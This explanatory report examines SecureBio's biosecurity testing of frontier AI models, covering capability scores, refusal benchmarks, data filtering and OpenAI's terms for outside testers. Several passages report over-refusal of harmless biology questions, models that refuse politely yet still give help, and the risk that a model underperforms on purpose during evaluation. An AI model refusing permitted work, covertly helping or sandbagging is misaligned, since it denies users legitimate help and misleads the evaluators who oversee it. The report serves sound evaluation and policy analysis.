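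Even with this leading result, Grok failed to refuse about four in ten of the hazardous tasks. A model could meet xAI's one-in-20 limit on openly restricted questions and still miss many disguised ones. SecureBio's BioTIER wouldn't reveal this weakness either, because it uses single prompts without files or tools. The post is about LatchBio's results, so it isn't evidence that xAI has stopped using SecureBio's tests.

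### Who tested Beam?

Reflection AI itself ran SecureBio's tests on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, nearly double SecureBio's figure of 31% for experts. Reflection AI gave each model all 100 questions three times.

Beam came first on this test, but that means little. Five models scored between 60% and 61%, and one percentage point is worth a single question. All 13 models beat the experts, and the lowest score was 48.3%. Beam ranked lower on most of the other tests:

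| Test | Beam | Expert comparison | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 31% | 1st |
| VCT, text-only | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 82.1% | Not given | 11th |
| ABC-Bench, Screening Evasion | 27.9% | Not given | 11th |

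Beam therefore ranked higher against its rivals on answering questions about dangerous viruses than on tasks using tools. The two agentic tasks used only ten DNA sequences each, so their rankings are rough.

The World-Class Biology scores also need caution. Reflection AI had three AI models grade the answers by majority vote, and all three were among the models it was comparing. The graders might have favored answers that resembled their own. The grading setup also differed from the one behind the 68% that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

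Reflection AI has no publicly known partnership with SecureBio. But the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology aren't public, so Reflection AI must have obtained them from SecureBio, directly or through someone else. Reflection AI ran the tests itself, with its own settings, whereas SecureBio's staff tested GPT-5.5 themselves.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which means that the model does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models. High scores therefore mattered little if those models had them too. Reflection AI also considered its small uplift trial, the real-world barriers to making a weapon, and how often Beam refused dangerous requests. On BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts it should have refused. Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other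 ten models exceeded 35.9%.

### Have all the frontier labs cited SecureBio?

Mueller and Donoughe's February 2026 claim covers model cards and risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Published documents confirm the claim for every company except Meta. Google cites SecureBio in its model reports, and xAI cites it in its model cards and risk framework.

Mueller and Donoughe don't identify the Meta document. It could be a model card or a risk framework, and a risk framework could mention a test without reporting any score. When Epoch AI reviewed developers' biological testing in June 2025, Meta had published almost no details about its tests of Llama 4, so the citation may have come later. It can't have been in a report on Muse Spark, Llama 4's successor, because Meta released that model after SecureBio made the claim. Reflection AI's results for Muse Glimmer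 show how a Meta model performs on SecureBio's tests, but not whether Meta used those tests in its own decisions.

Whether "all" is accurate also depends on which companies count as frontier labs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published safety policies, including Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere. Amazon doesn't appear to report using the VCT or any of SecureBio's other current tests. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) includes WMDP and LAB-Bench among its automated biology tests, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes WMDP and ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench. SecureBio contributed to WMDP, but WMDP is a weaker measure of practical skill than the VCT.

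Epoch AI's June 2025 review found no published results from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which make open-weight models. They may have published some since, as xAI did two months later for Grok 4.

### What makes a score binding?

The table summarizes what each developer reports. "Trigger" means a published score on the SecureBio test that would commit the developer to a particular action.

| Model | SecureBio test | Who ran it | Trigger | What followed |
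|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VMQA | Google | None published | Google judged the model to be below its critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | VMQA | Google | None published | An early warning and more safeguards, mainly because of red-teaming and general capabilities |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VCT | Google | None published | No early warning, but safeguards stayed |
| Grok 4 | VCT, text-only | xAI | None for the VCT; a separate limit on answers to restricted questions | Topic filters, which xAI attributes to Grok's biology capabilities |
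| Grok 4.20 | VCT | xAI | None in the card | Input filters, which xAI attributes to its biology and chemistry results |
| Grok 4.6 | None in xAI's September post | LatchBio ran its own tests | None in the post | xAI publicized LatchBio's results |
| Meta's models | SecureBio reports a citation without naming the test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite | Apparently none, apart from its contribution to WMDP | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
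| Beam | Four question sets, two ABC-Bench tasks and BioTIER | Reflection AI | None; it compares Beam with other open models | A "Limited" rating and release of the weights |

A shared test is useful even when its results trigger no action. Reflection AI, for example, could compare models from companies in several countries without relying on what those companies had published about themselves. But scores in different model cards are hard to compare, because Google began with a single-answer version, xAI left out the images for Grok 4, and Reflection AI used a newer set of questions. Comparisons on SecureBio's own dashboard avoid most of these problems.

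Developers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar scores. SecureBio measured GPT-5's reasoning version at 53.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and OpenAI treated that model as High. Beam scored 61% on a later release of the test, and Reflection AI rated Beam's risk Limited. The exact scores aren't comparable, but the ratings differ mostly because the companies asked different questions. OpenAI asks whether a model could meaningfully help a novice, while Reflection AI asks whether its model adds to the risk from models that people can already download.

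Reflection AI's question is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would do little good if an equally capable model were already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each new model can be slightly more capable than the last and count as a small change, while the total risk from open models keeps growing. A fixed threshold would eventually stop this only if the developer had committed to act on it.

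OpenAI and Anthropic have published score thresholds for some of SecureBio's tests, but they treat the results as evidence, not as automatic triggers. xAI's limit of one in 20 restricted questions is the closest to a binding rule, because xAI made it a condition of deployment. Developers can still drop such limits. xAI dropped its proposed VCT threshold within six months, and the Grok 4 card it published on the same day as the revised framework reported scores at least four times the draft's example threshold of 15%.

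## What has SecureBio contributed to the safeguards themselves?

SecureBio's best-documented contribution to safeguards is its advice to OpenAI. Its experts helped OpenAI work out how someone might misuse a model in biology, and OpenAI designed its 2025 safeguards around the result. SecureBio also says its material for removing dangerous topics from training data was used for several frontier models, but hasn't named them. Its refusal test, BioTIER, measures whether safeguards block the right questions.

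### The April 2025 recommendation

SecureBio published the VCT in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The same week, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) recommended two levels of access to models with such skills. By default, filters would stop a model from giving detailed instructions for manipulating dangerous pathogens, such as those on the US select agent list. Researchers who showed that their work was legitimate could have the filters removed. The article was a guest commentary, not a statement by SecureBio, but Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made much the same proposal to TIME.

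The commentary also urged developers not to make AI agents with these skills easily available to unvetted users, and not to wait for proof of danger before building safeguards. Building them can take months, because a developer first has to define which questions a model should refuse, then gather examples to train the model and its filters, gather more examples to test them, and install them in every product.

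The commentary treated VCT scores as a reasonable proxy for useful virology skill. It claimed that public models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because they could spread skills from a few hundred top virologists to hundreds of millions of users. The later laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better overall than those with only the internet, counts against such a large increase. But restricting access with the filters could be worthwhile even if the added risk is much smaller, because few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens.

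### What the developers said, and when

According to Chow's TIME report on the test, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the researchers sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. The companies probably saw an early version, since xAI quoted a best score of 35.4% in February, below the 43.8% that o3 had reached by April.

| Developer | Response reported by TIME | Timing of safeguards |
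|---|---|---|
| xAI | A February draft framework that listed safeguards it might use for virology | The draft came after the results; xAI reported working filters in August |
| OpenAI | New system-level protections for o3 and o4-mini, released the week before | Launched after the companies received the results, but probably begun earlier |
| Anthropic | VCT scores in its system cards, with no specific safeguard proposed | ASL-3 followed in May |
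| Google | No comment | Extra safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think followed in August |

The link between SecureBio's work and a developer's safeguards is strongest for xAI. Chow describes xAI's risk framework as a response to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) results, and the draft framework used both the VCT and the experts' average score. The test clearly shaped the part on virology, though it probably wasn't why xAI wrote a risk policy in the first place. However, xAI said only that it would "potentially utilize" safeguards such as refusal training and filters.

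OpenAI told TIME that it had run a thousand-hour red-teaming campaign in which 98.7% of unsafe biological conversations were blocked. In July it described its biological safeguards as building on more than a year of work, so it had started by the middle of 2024. TIME doesn't specify when OpenAI received the VCT results, but "months ago" suggests the winter of 2024–25. If so, the results could have added urgency to OpenAI's work but couldn't have started it.

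OpenAI's planned program for vetted scientists closely resembled the two levels of access that the commentary had proposed. The program would give these scientists detailed answers to dual-use questions but still block help with weapons. OpenAI doesn't credit the commentary, and the idea is simple enough that the company could have reached it independently.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of training data

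A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. If a developer removes dangerous material from that text, the model may never learn it. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the knowledge in place.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes several tools for finding such material, including keyword filters and trained classifiers. A developer might combine them like this:

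1. Biologists list the topics that are dangerous enough to remove.
2. A keyword filter picks out documents that might cover those topics.
3. A classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, judges which of these documents are dangerous.
4. The developer removes them and trains the model on the rest.
5. Testers check whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and has kept the useful knowledge around it.

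SecureBio's lists of dangerous topics belong to the first step. Its training datasets may have been for the classifiers in the third step or for teaching models what to refuse, but Mueller and Donoughe don't explain what the datasets contained.

The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes harmless material, and the loss can be large because dangerous documents are so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a collection has 10 million biology documents and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would remove 950 dangerous documents, miss 50, and remove almost 100,000 harmless ones.

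Even a 1% loss could matter, because it would fall mostly on virology and neighboring fields, where harmless papers look most like dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same knowledge of pathogens helps models assist with vaccines and disease research. A precise list of topics can reduce this loss, so biologists' judgment is especially valuable at the first step.

Filtering doesn't guarantee that a model lacks a dangerous ability either. The Forum warns that a model may develop one by combining pieces of harmless information. SecureBio also took part in a study of models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports the study's finding that harmful knowledge can persist despite filtering. Those models differ a lot from chatbots, so the finding may not apply to the models that SecureBio helped filter.

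Mueller and Donoughe say that their work on training data reduces a model's capacity for catastrophic misuse while preserving its beneficial abilities, but they give no measurements of either effect. It is also unclear whether any developer has confirmed using SecureBio's material. The claim is plausible, since the Forum reports that some but not all of its members mention data filtering in their safety frameworks. But OpenAI doesn't include data filtering among the safeguards it describes for ChatGPT agent, the model for which it publicly acknowledged SecureBio's advice.

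The closest thing to a public link is Reflection AI's description of BioTIER as based on SecureBio's "refusal and data filtering taxonomy", which suggests that the topic lists and the refusal test are related. But Reflection AI doesn't report using that taxonomy to filter Beam's training data. It describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise inappropriate content, and plans more specific filters for individual harms.

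### SecureBio's part in OpenAI's threat model

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how they would do it and where the system could help them. While preparing for its first High model in 2025, OpenAI developed a biology threat model with outside specialists. It then had a wider group of experts review the threat model, and SecureBio is the only organization OpenAI names from that group.

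OpenAI and the experts broke a biological attack down into steps and looked for the critical ones. A step counted as critical if failing at it would stop an attacker or slow them down significantly, several kinds of attacker would face it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI then looked for weaknesses in its own products that someone might exploit at those steps, and chose countermeasures.

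It used the results to sort biological content into three main categories:

- help with making weapons, which is unlikely to have any legitimate purpose
- substantial help with designing, altering, growing or using a self-replicating biological agent, which could serve medicine or misuse
- general explanations that wouldn't directly enable someone to do laboratory work

These categories underlie most of the safeguards that OpenAI activated with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI used the categories to train the model on what to refuse, monitor its answers and find suspicious accounts. Sharing categories makes the safeguards consistent, but a mistake in the categories could weaken all of these safeguards at once. The Frontier Model Forum recommends layers of protection that fail independently of each other, and layers that share definitions are only partly independent.

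The threat model also affected what OpenAI protected against. During this process, experts warned that a model could help other experts with known threats, and OpenAI addressed this danger before the launch. OpenAI doesn't say which experts gave the warning.

OpenAI also concluded that an attacker would have to use the model persistently for weeks or months, which is a good reason to monitor accounts as well as individual answers. Anthropic's own advisers, who also included people from SecureBio, told it something similar. SecureBio may have given both companies this advice, though other biosecurity experts could easily have reached the same view.

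OpenAI's account is better evidence of influence on safeguards than a VCT score in a system card, because OpenAI explains what it built from the threat model. But the account doesn't show how much SecureBio changed, since the experts may have rewritten large parts of the threat model or mostly approved what OpenAI already had.

### Which questions should a model refuse?

Developers need to know where to draw the line between dangerous and useful biology, and BioTIER is SecureBio's attempt to draw it. SecureBio developed the underlying categories with several partners, including RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains who should get answers to each set:

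| Set | Prompts | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk topics | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Refuse the general public but answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including topics close to the boundary | 144 | Always answer |

This is a more detailed version of the access rule proposed in April 2025. SecureBio also recommends removing the highest-risk material from pretraining data, with an exception for researchers who check how well the filtering worked. It admits that vetting is difficult because confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions.

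In *BioTIER*, SecureBio gave each model every prompt ten times, without access to tools. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer with a warning attached still counts as an answer, while a vague reply without the requested information counts as a refusal. A model that refuses politely and then helps, as GPT-5.5 had sometimes done, is therefore less likely to pass. But the graders don't check whether an answer is correct or useful, so the score measures a model's willingness to answer, not how much harm the answer could do.

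### Results for 52 models

SecureBio published results for 52 models from ten developers in July 2026. The share of prompts that a model correctly refused ranged from 5.6%, for an open-weight DeepSeek model, to 96.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The leading Claude models also refused harmless questions most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, whereas most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly on topics close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, not on ordinary biology.

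The results for Anthropic's models also show how much a decision about safeguards can matter. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without ASL-3 protections, refused only 28.1%. SecureBio attributes the contrast between Anthropic's strongest models and the others to ASL-3. The two models differ in other ways, but a gap of more than 60 percentage points is hard to explain without the extra protections.

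In SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts, the highest rate of any open-weight model tested. Reflection AI recorded 61.3% for the same model, using fewer runs and different graders, including gpt-oss-120b itself. Comparing BioTIER scores from different testers therefore requires as much caution as comparing VCT scores.

In Reflection AI's results, Beam refused 67.3% of the dual-use prompts but only 62.9% of the highest-risk ones, which SecureBio considers more important to refuse. It answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, slightly fewer than any other model in the comparison.

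Developers can also use BioTIER to find gaps in their safeguards. One highest-risk theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models failed to refuse, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. SecureBio has withheld the theme's name from the public, but developers can request access to the test, so they could identify and fix this gap before releasing a model.

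The wide range of scores supports a complaint Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made to TIME in 2025. He said the most responsible companies were spending time and money on this work while others didn't have to, and he wanted governments to require testing before release. SecureBio also argues that strict safeguards on one model offer limited protection if a similarly capable model without them is freely available.

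### How reliable are the refusal scores?

BioTIER suggests that only a few models refuse too many harmless questions, but the results of *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging. *RefusalBench* contains 141 research prompts in groups of three, with the same framing within each group and only the level of biological risk changed. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. According to the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, these nine refused between 3% and 91% of the harmless ones.

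The two tests gave very different results for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It refused almost every prompt on RefusalBench, including 91% of the harmless ones, but less than 30% of the dangerous prompts on BioTIER. Differences in the prompts or the setup must account for much of this gap. A developer that adjusted its safeguards to do well on one test could still do badly on the other.

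Safeguards can also change after a model's release. SecureBio retested four models on July 2, within weeks of their first tests:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first test | July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Gemini lost little usefulness while becoming much stricter on dangerous topics. It apparently became stricter because Google had added a filter around the model. SecureBio doesn't claim credit for that change, and Google could have had its own reasons for it.

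These shifts limit what readers can learn about safeguards from a system card. A card describes a model around the time of its release, but a developer can tighten or loosen the filters a few weeks later. SecureBio now runs a public tracker that could reveal such changes even if the developer doesn't announce them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's response

When SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after the limited release, the model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90%. GPT-5, released almost a year earlier, had refused 73.4% in the comparison of 52 models, so OpenAI's newer model was apparently no stricter.

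SecureBio doesn't say whether OpenAI's filters were on for this test. OpenAI had turned them off for the pre-release assessment. If they were still off, the product customers used would probably have refused more.

Part of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may also come from a disagreement about what models should refuse. SecureBio found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT agent deliberately allowed general explanations that wouldn't directly help with laboratory work. If OpenAI applied a similar policy to GPT-5.6, some of the answers that lowered the model's score may have been ones OpenAI intended it to give. To settle this, SecureBio would need to grade how dangerous the answers were, and it plans to add such grading.

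SecureBio's post on the results includes no reply from OpenAI, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has responded elsewhere. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, after SecureBio's assessment, and the new version gave safer answers to dual-use questions in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI hasn't linked this improvement to BioTIER.

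## On what terms does SecureBio get access to unreleased models?

OpenAI decides which version of a model SecureBio sees, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. These terms have varied between assessments. SecureBio had helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its versions of GPT-5.5 could all still refuse requests. OpenAI also says it reviews and approves what outside testers publish, which is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's promises about its own reports.

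### The terms of four assessments

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access dates | Not stated; launched July 17, 2025 | Unclear; card published August 7, 2025 | April 2 to 9, 2026 | Not in either summary; limited release on June 26, 2026 |
| Versions | One, through the ChatGPT interface | An ordinary and a helpful-only version | Two checkpoints | Two checkpoints and a railfree version |
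| System-level filters | Not stated | Unclear | Off | Off |
| Learned refusals | Removed | Removed in the helpful-only version | Present in both checkpoints | Removed in the railfree version |
| Staff and time | Eight staff; two virologists red-teamed for about 10 hours | Automated tests, ten runs each | Three scientists talked with the model for about 22 hours | Specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics; hours not in either summary |
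| Who published results | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and SecureBio | OpenAI and SecureBio |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers by default receive models meant for release. OpenAI gives them helpful-only models or confidential information when it thinks an evaluation needs either.

The gpt-oss assessment isn't in the table because OpenAI mainly wanted reviewers to check its methods rather than repeat its work. It chose this approach because few organizations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure to train a model to be as dangerous as possible.

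### Testing by hand and testing in a week

SecureBio's staff tried only 55 questions, from four question sets, on ChatGPT agent because they typed them by hand. The tests of GPT-5 were automated, and ten runs of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) alone produce 3,220 answers.

SecureBio's hand-run tests of ChatGPT agent could reveal a large jump over o3 but were too small to rule out a modest one. ChatGPT agent failed all 15 hard VCT questions that SecureBio tried, but a model with a 10% chance of answering each one correctly would still fail all 15 about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, SecureBio tried only five hard questions, and a model with the same 10% chance would fail all five 59% of the time.

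SecureBio also had little control over what it was testing. When the agent began answering after a single short step, SecureBio could report the change but apparently couldn't restore the earlier behavior. A tester with a fixed checkpoint can repeat a test on the same model when a result looks strange.

SecureBio had access to fixed checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for only about a week. That was enough time for its automated tests and about seven hours of conversation per scientist, but far too little for an uplift trial. SecureBio didn't attempt systematic jailbreaking, which can take enormous resources. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

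Limited computing can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government cybersecurity test in which results improved by up to 59% when the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Results were still improving at the higher limit. The same may not be true of biology tasks, but a score from a short assessment is best treated as a minimum.

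The software used to run a model can also affect its test results. OpenAI now asks outside testers to run its models through Codex at least once. SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench with a general-purpose setup the month before OpenAI published this request. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had results both with and without Codex. Using Codex made little difference on the question sets, but it could matter more in long tasks, where an agent has to keep track of its work and recover from errors. Some of the apparent progress between models on such tasks could therefore come from better software.

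### When refusals hide what a model can do

Refusals make a score less certain because each refused run could have scored anywhere from 0 to 1. If a model refuses 80% of its runs and averages 0.9 on the rest, its average could have been anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98 if it had attempted every run.

Testers usually narrow this range by assuming that the model would have done as well in the runs it refused as in the ones it completed. This assumption is fairly reasonable when the runs repeat one task, though the estimate is rough if only a few runs remain. It is less reasonable for a set of different questions, because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the rest.

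GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing on three of SecureBio's four question sets, so refusals barely affected its scores there. On ABLE, refusals left SecureBio with little to analyze. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times, but every run of the planning task contained a refusal, so it could not calculate a refusal-corrected score for that task.

Refusals also hindered the conversations with scientists. SecureBio writes that it struggled to find the limits of the models' knowledge because they tended to refuse questions in two of the experts' specialist areas of virology. On topics outside virology, the later checkpoint refused less and gave consistently strong answers. SecureBio therefore learned least about GPT-5.5's knowledge of virology, the field that mattered most.

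With the filters off and the refusals in place, the setup was best suited to testing how much protection the model's own training gives if someone gets past the filters, which is useful to know because filters can fail. But a month after the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI wrote that in tests of capability "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". By that standard, the ABLE test was a measurement failure, and OpenAI could probably have prevented it by supplying a helpful-only version.

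In the GPT-5.6 assessment, SecureBio could measure the model's ability to evade DNA screening only with the railfree version, because the launch candidate refused that task. A helpful-only model isn't a perfect substitute for the launch version, since the extra training can make its answers worse, as it may have done with GPT-5, so testers learn most when they have both.

### What CAISI and METR received

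OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) better access to GPT-5.5 than it gave SecureBio. According to OpenAI, CAISI had a representative launch checkpoint and a second checkpoint with reduced refusals for its biological tests. The second checkpoint may still have refused some requests, but CAISI could at least compare the two.

OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have trusted a government agency more with a dangerous version, or the version may not have been ready when SecureBio's week began. SecureBio may not have asked for one, though its published policy is to ask. OpenAI probably has no general rule against giving such models to nonprofits, because SecureBio had received helpful-only models the year before and received another for GPT-5.6.

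CAISI also had a different task, which was to examine how the model could help experts in national-security scenarios, while SecureBio ran tests that it also uses on other companies' models. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its partnerships with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute led to "concrete improvements" to its systems. But OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes CAISI's work in only two short paragraphs, so outsiders know much less about CAISI's testing than about SecureBio's.

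For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). METR also received OpenAI's guide to using Codex and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

Neither OpenAI's nor SecureBio's summary of the biological assessment mentions access to the model's raw reasoning. Such access could help testers tell whether a wrong answer was deliberate, since even a helpful-only model might underperform on purpose without refusing. OpenAI says it gives testers reasoning when they need it to look for deception or deliberate underperformance, and names METR and Apollo Research, another outside tester, as having used it.

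### What outside testers agree to

OpenAI requires outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which it describes as illustrative. They include these terms:

- Testers may use their work for noncommercial research and publication, but they must first get OpenAI's written approval.
- The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and so is any work that a tester creates with those models.
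- The terms of the contract are themselves confidential.

Under the excerpted terms, a version of a model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it. OpenAI doesn't normally release helpful-only versions, so a tester with this contract would need permission to publish results from testing one, even after the ordinary model had launched. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. It isn't clear whether SecureBio's contracts use the same wording.

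OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check gives OpenAI more room to object, because a company and a tester can disagree about whether a statement is accurate. METR discloses at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text.

SecureBio describes a narrower arrangement, in which developers see its reports before publication to identify confidential business information but have no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio's contract resembles the published excerpts, OpenAI could still block a whole report by withholding approval. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or may be describing how the review works in practice.

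The GPT-5.5 report is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't use the review to suppress criticism. It describes refusals that contained useful help, a finding that OpenAI left out of its own summary. But readers can't tell what, if anything, SecureBio removed or reworded after the review.

### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's principles

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organizations that test AI systems. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the network's public launch in San Diego, along with a new standard for independent evaluations. The speakers included Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio and staff from METR and RAND. SecureBio says it helped write the forum's AEF-1 standard. In July 2026 it published its Principles and Practices for Model Assessment, which explain how it meets AEF-1 and add some rules of its own.

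SecureBio aims to test versions as close as possible to the planned release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests versions without filters or safety training. It promises to disclose which versions it had and to say so publicly if its access was too limited to judge something important. These rules bind only SecureBio, so the developer can refuse any request.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its reports. Developers can still make suggestions, as when OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from GPT-5.6. Such advice is less worrying than most influence because it tends to raise scores, which makes a model look more dangerous. The section on conflicts of interest also bars developers from controlling SecureBio's research and covers the disclosure of funding.

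The disclosure rules require SecureBio to report its results, its test settings, the software around the model and the period of access, except for hazardous details and protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, SecureBio checks whether a topic is in the part of BioTIER that models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. It promises to say whether anything it removes materially affects its conclusions.

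SecureBio also has rules to protect its tests. Developers may not train on any part of them. When SecureBio runs a private test itself, it doesn't share the answers with the developer, and it reports only overall statistics so that the developer can't tune a model to particular tasks. These rules keep the tests useful for later models, but they make the results harder to act on, because a developer can't tell from an average score which requests its model should have refused.

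The rules can't stop a developer from seeing the questions, because they pass through its servers. For the GPT-5 assessments, OpenAI says it offered "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it wouldn't store a tester's exchanges with the model. Neither OpenAI nor SecureBio appears to have said whether SecureBio had this protection.

### Do the two OpenAI reports follow the rules?

Both assessments mostly follow SecureBio's principles, though the GPT-5.5 report has some gaps. SecureBio published the principles after both assessments, but says it follows them in every assessment.

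| Practice | GPT-5.5 report | GPT-5.6 Sol summary post |
|---|---|---|
| Test a version close to the release | Two checkpoints, slightly different from the released model | A representative launch candidate |
| Request a version without filters or refusals | Filters off, refusals present; no mention of a request | Received a railfree version |
| Disclose versions and access dates | Both | Versions only |
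| Say where access was insufficient | Says that refusals limited the analysis, but doesn't call the access insufficient | No such statement |
| Keep control of the method | Not stated | Stated |
| Explain the effect of redactions | Redacts some details without explaining the effect | No redactions mentioned |
| Publish an independent report | Yes | Yes |

The omissions in the GPT-5.6 column may not be failures, because SecureBio put its detailed methods in a longer technical report. The post is also worded slightly more cautiously than the principles, since SecureBio says only that it "aims to follow" the forum's guidelines.

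The most important gap in SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report concerns access. The report says that refusals spoiled much of the ABLE test and gives refusal rates for each task, but it doesn't say that a helpful-only version would have solved the problem or whether SecureBio asked for one. It also doesn't mention that CAISI received a version with reduced refusals, which OpenAI's card discloses. The report leaves out OpenAI's review and who paid for the work.

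The missing explanation of redactions matters less, because readers can still follow the example, in which a model refused a request but still gave help. SecureBio replaced the harmful purpose and the names of the recommended tools with descriptions in brackets. Printing those details would have disclosed information that the model should have withheld.

### What remains undisclosed

SecureBio's contracts with OpenAI don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have blocked either report, or whether SecureBio has any right to the access it requests. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group saw SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI settled its release plans, though the group had time to consider them in the two weeks before OpenAI published the system card.

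The terms may change again. In a 2026 post about outside cybersecurity tests of its models, OpenAI said it would review its approach to third-party testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It was responding to security incidents, so it may become more reluctant to grant such requests. If that reluctance extended to biology, SecureBio would lose a lot, because its most informative results on GPT-5.6 came from the model with the fewest safeguards.

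There appears to be no public record of another developer giving SecureBio comparable access. SecureBio says it has done several assessments before release, but the two examples it gives in its principles are both OpenAI models. Anthropic, xAI and Reflection AI ran SecureBio's tests themselves, and Google DeepMind hasn't named its outside testers for biological risks. An assessment done under a strict confidentiality agreement might leave no public record.

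Unequal access affects SecureBio's rankings of models from different companies. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters off, but it has to test a competitor's public model, with safeguards in place, unless that company makes the same arrangement. An OpenAI model can therefore rank above a rival partly because OpenAI gave SecureBio a less restricted version.

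## How independent is SecureBio of the developers it tests?

SecureBio decides what it writes about a model, but it relies on developers for access to unreleased models and for part of its income. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment, and a foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI has since given SecureBio its largest publicly known grant. SecureBio has still published findings that reflect badly on OpenAI's models. Nothing in its published work shows that it changed a result to please a funder, but a slight bias toward generous assessments would be much harder to detect.

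### Where the money comes from

Before 2026, SecureBio's largest published grants came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a November 2024 grant of $4 million over three years. Five other grants bring the published total to about $9.5 million.

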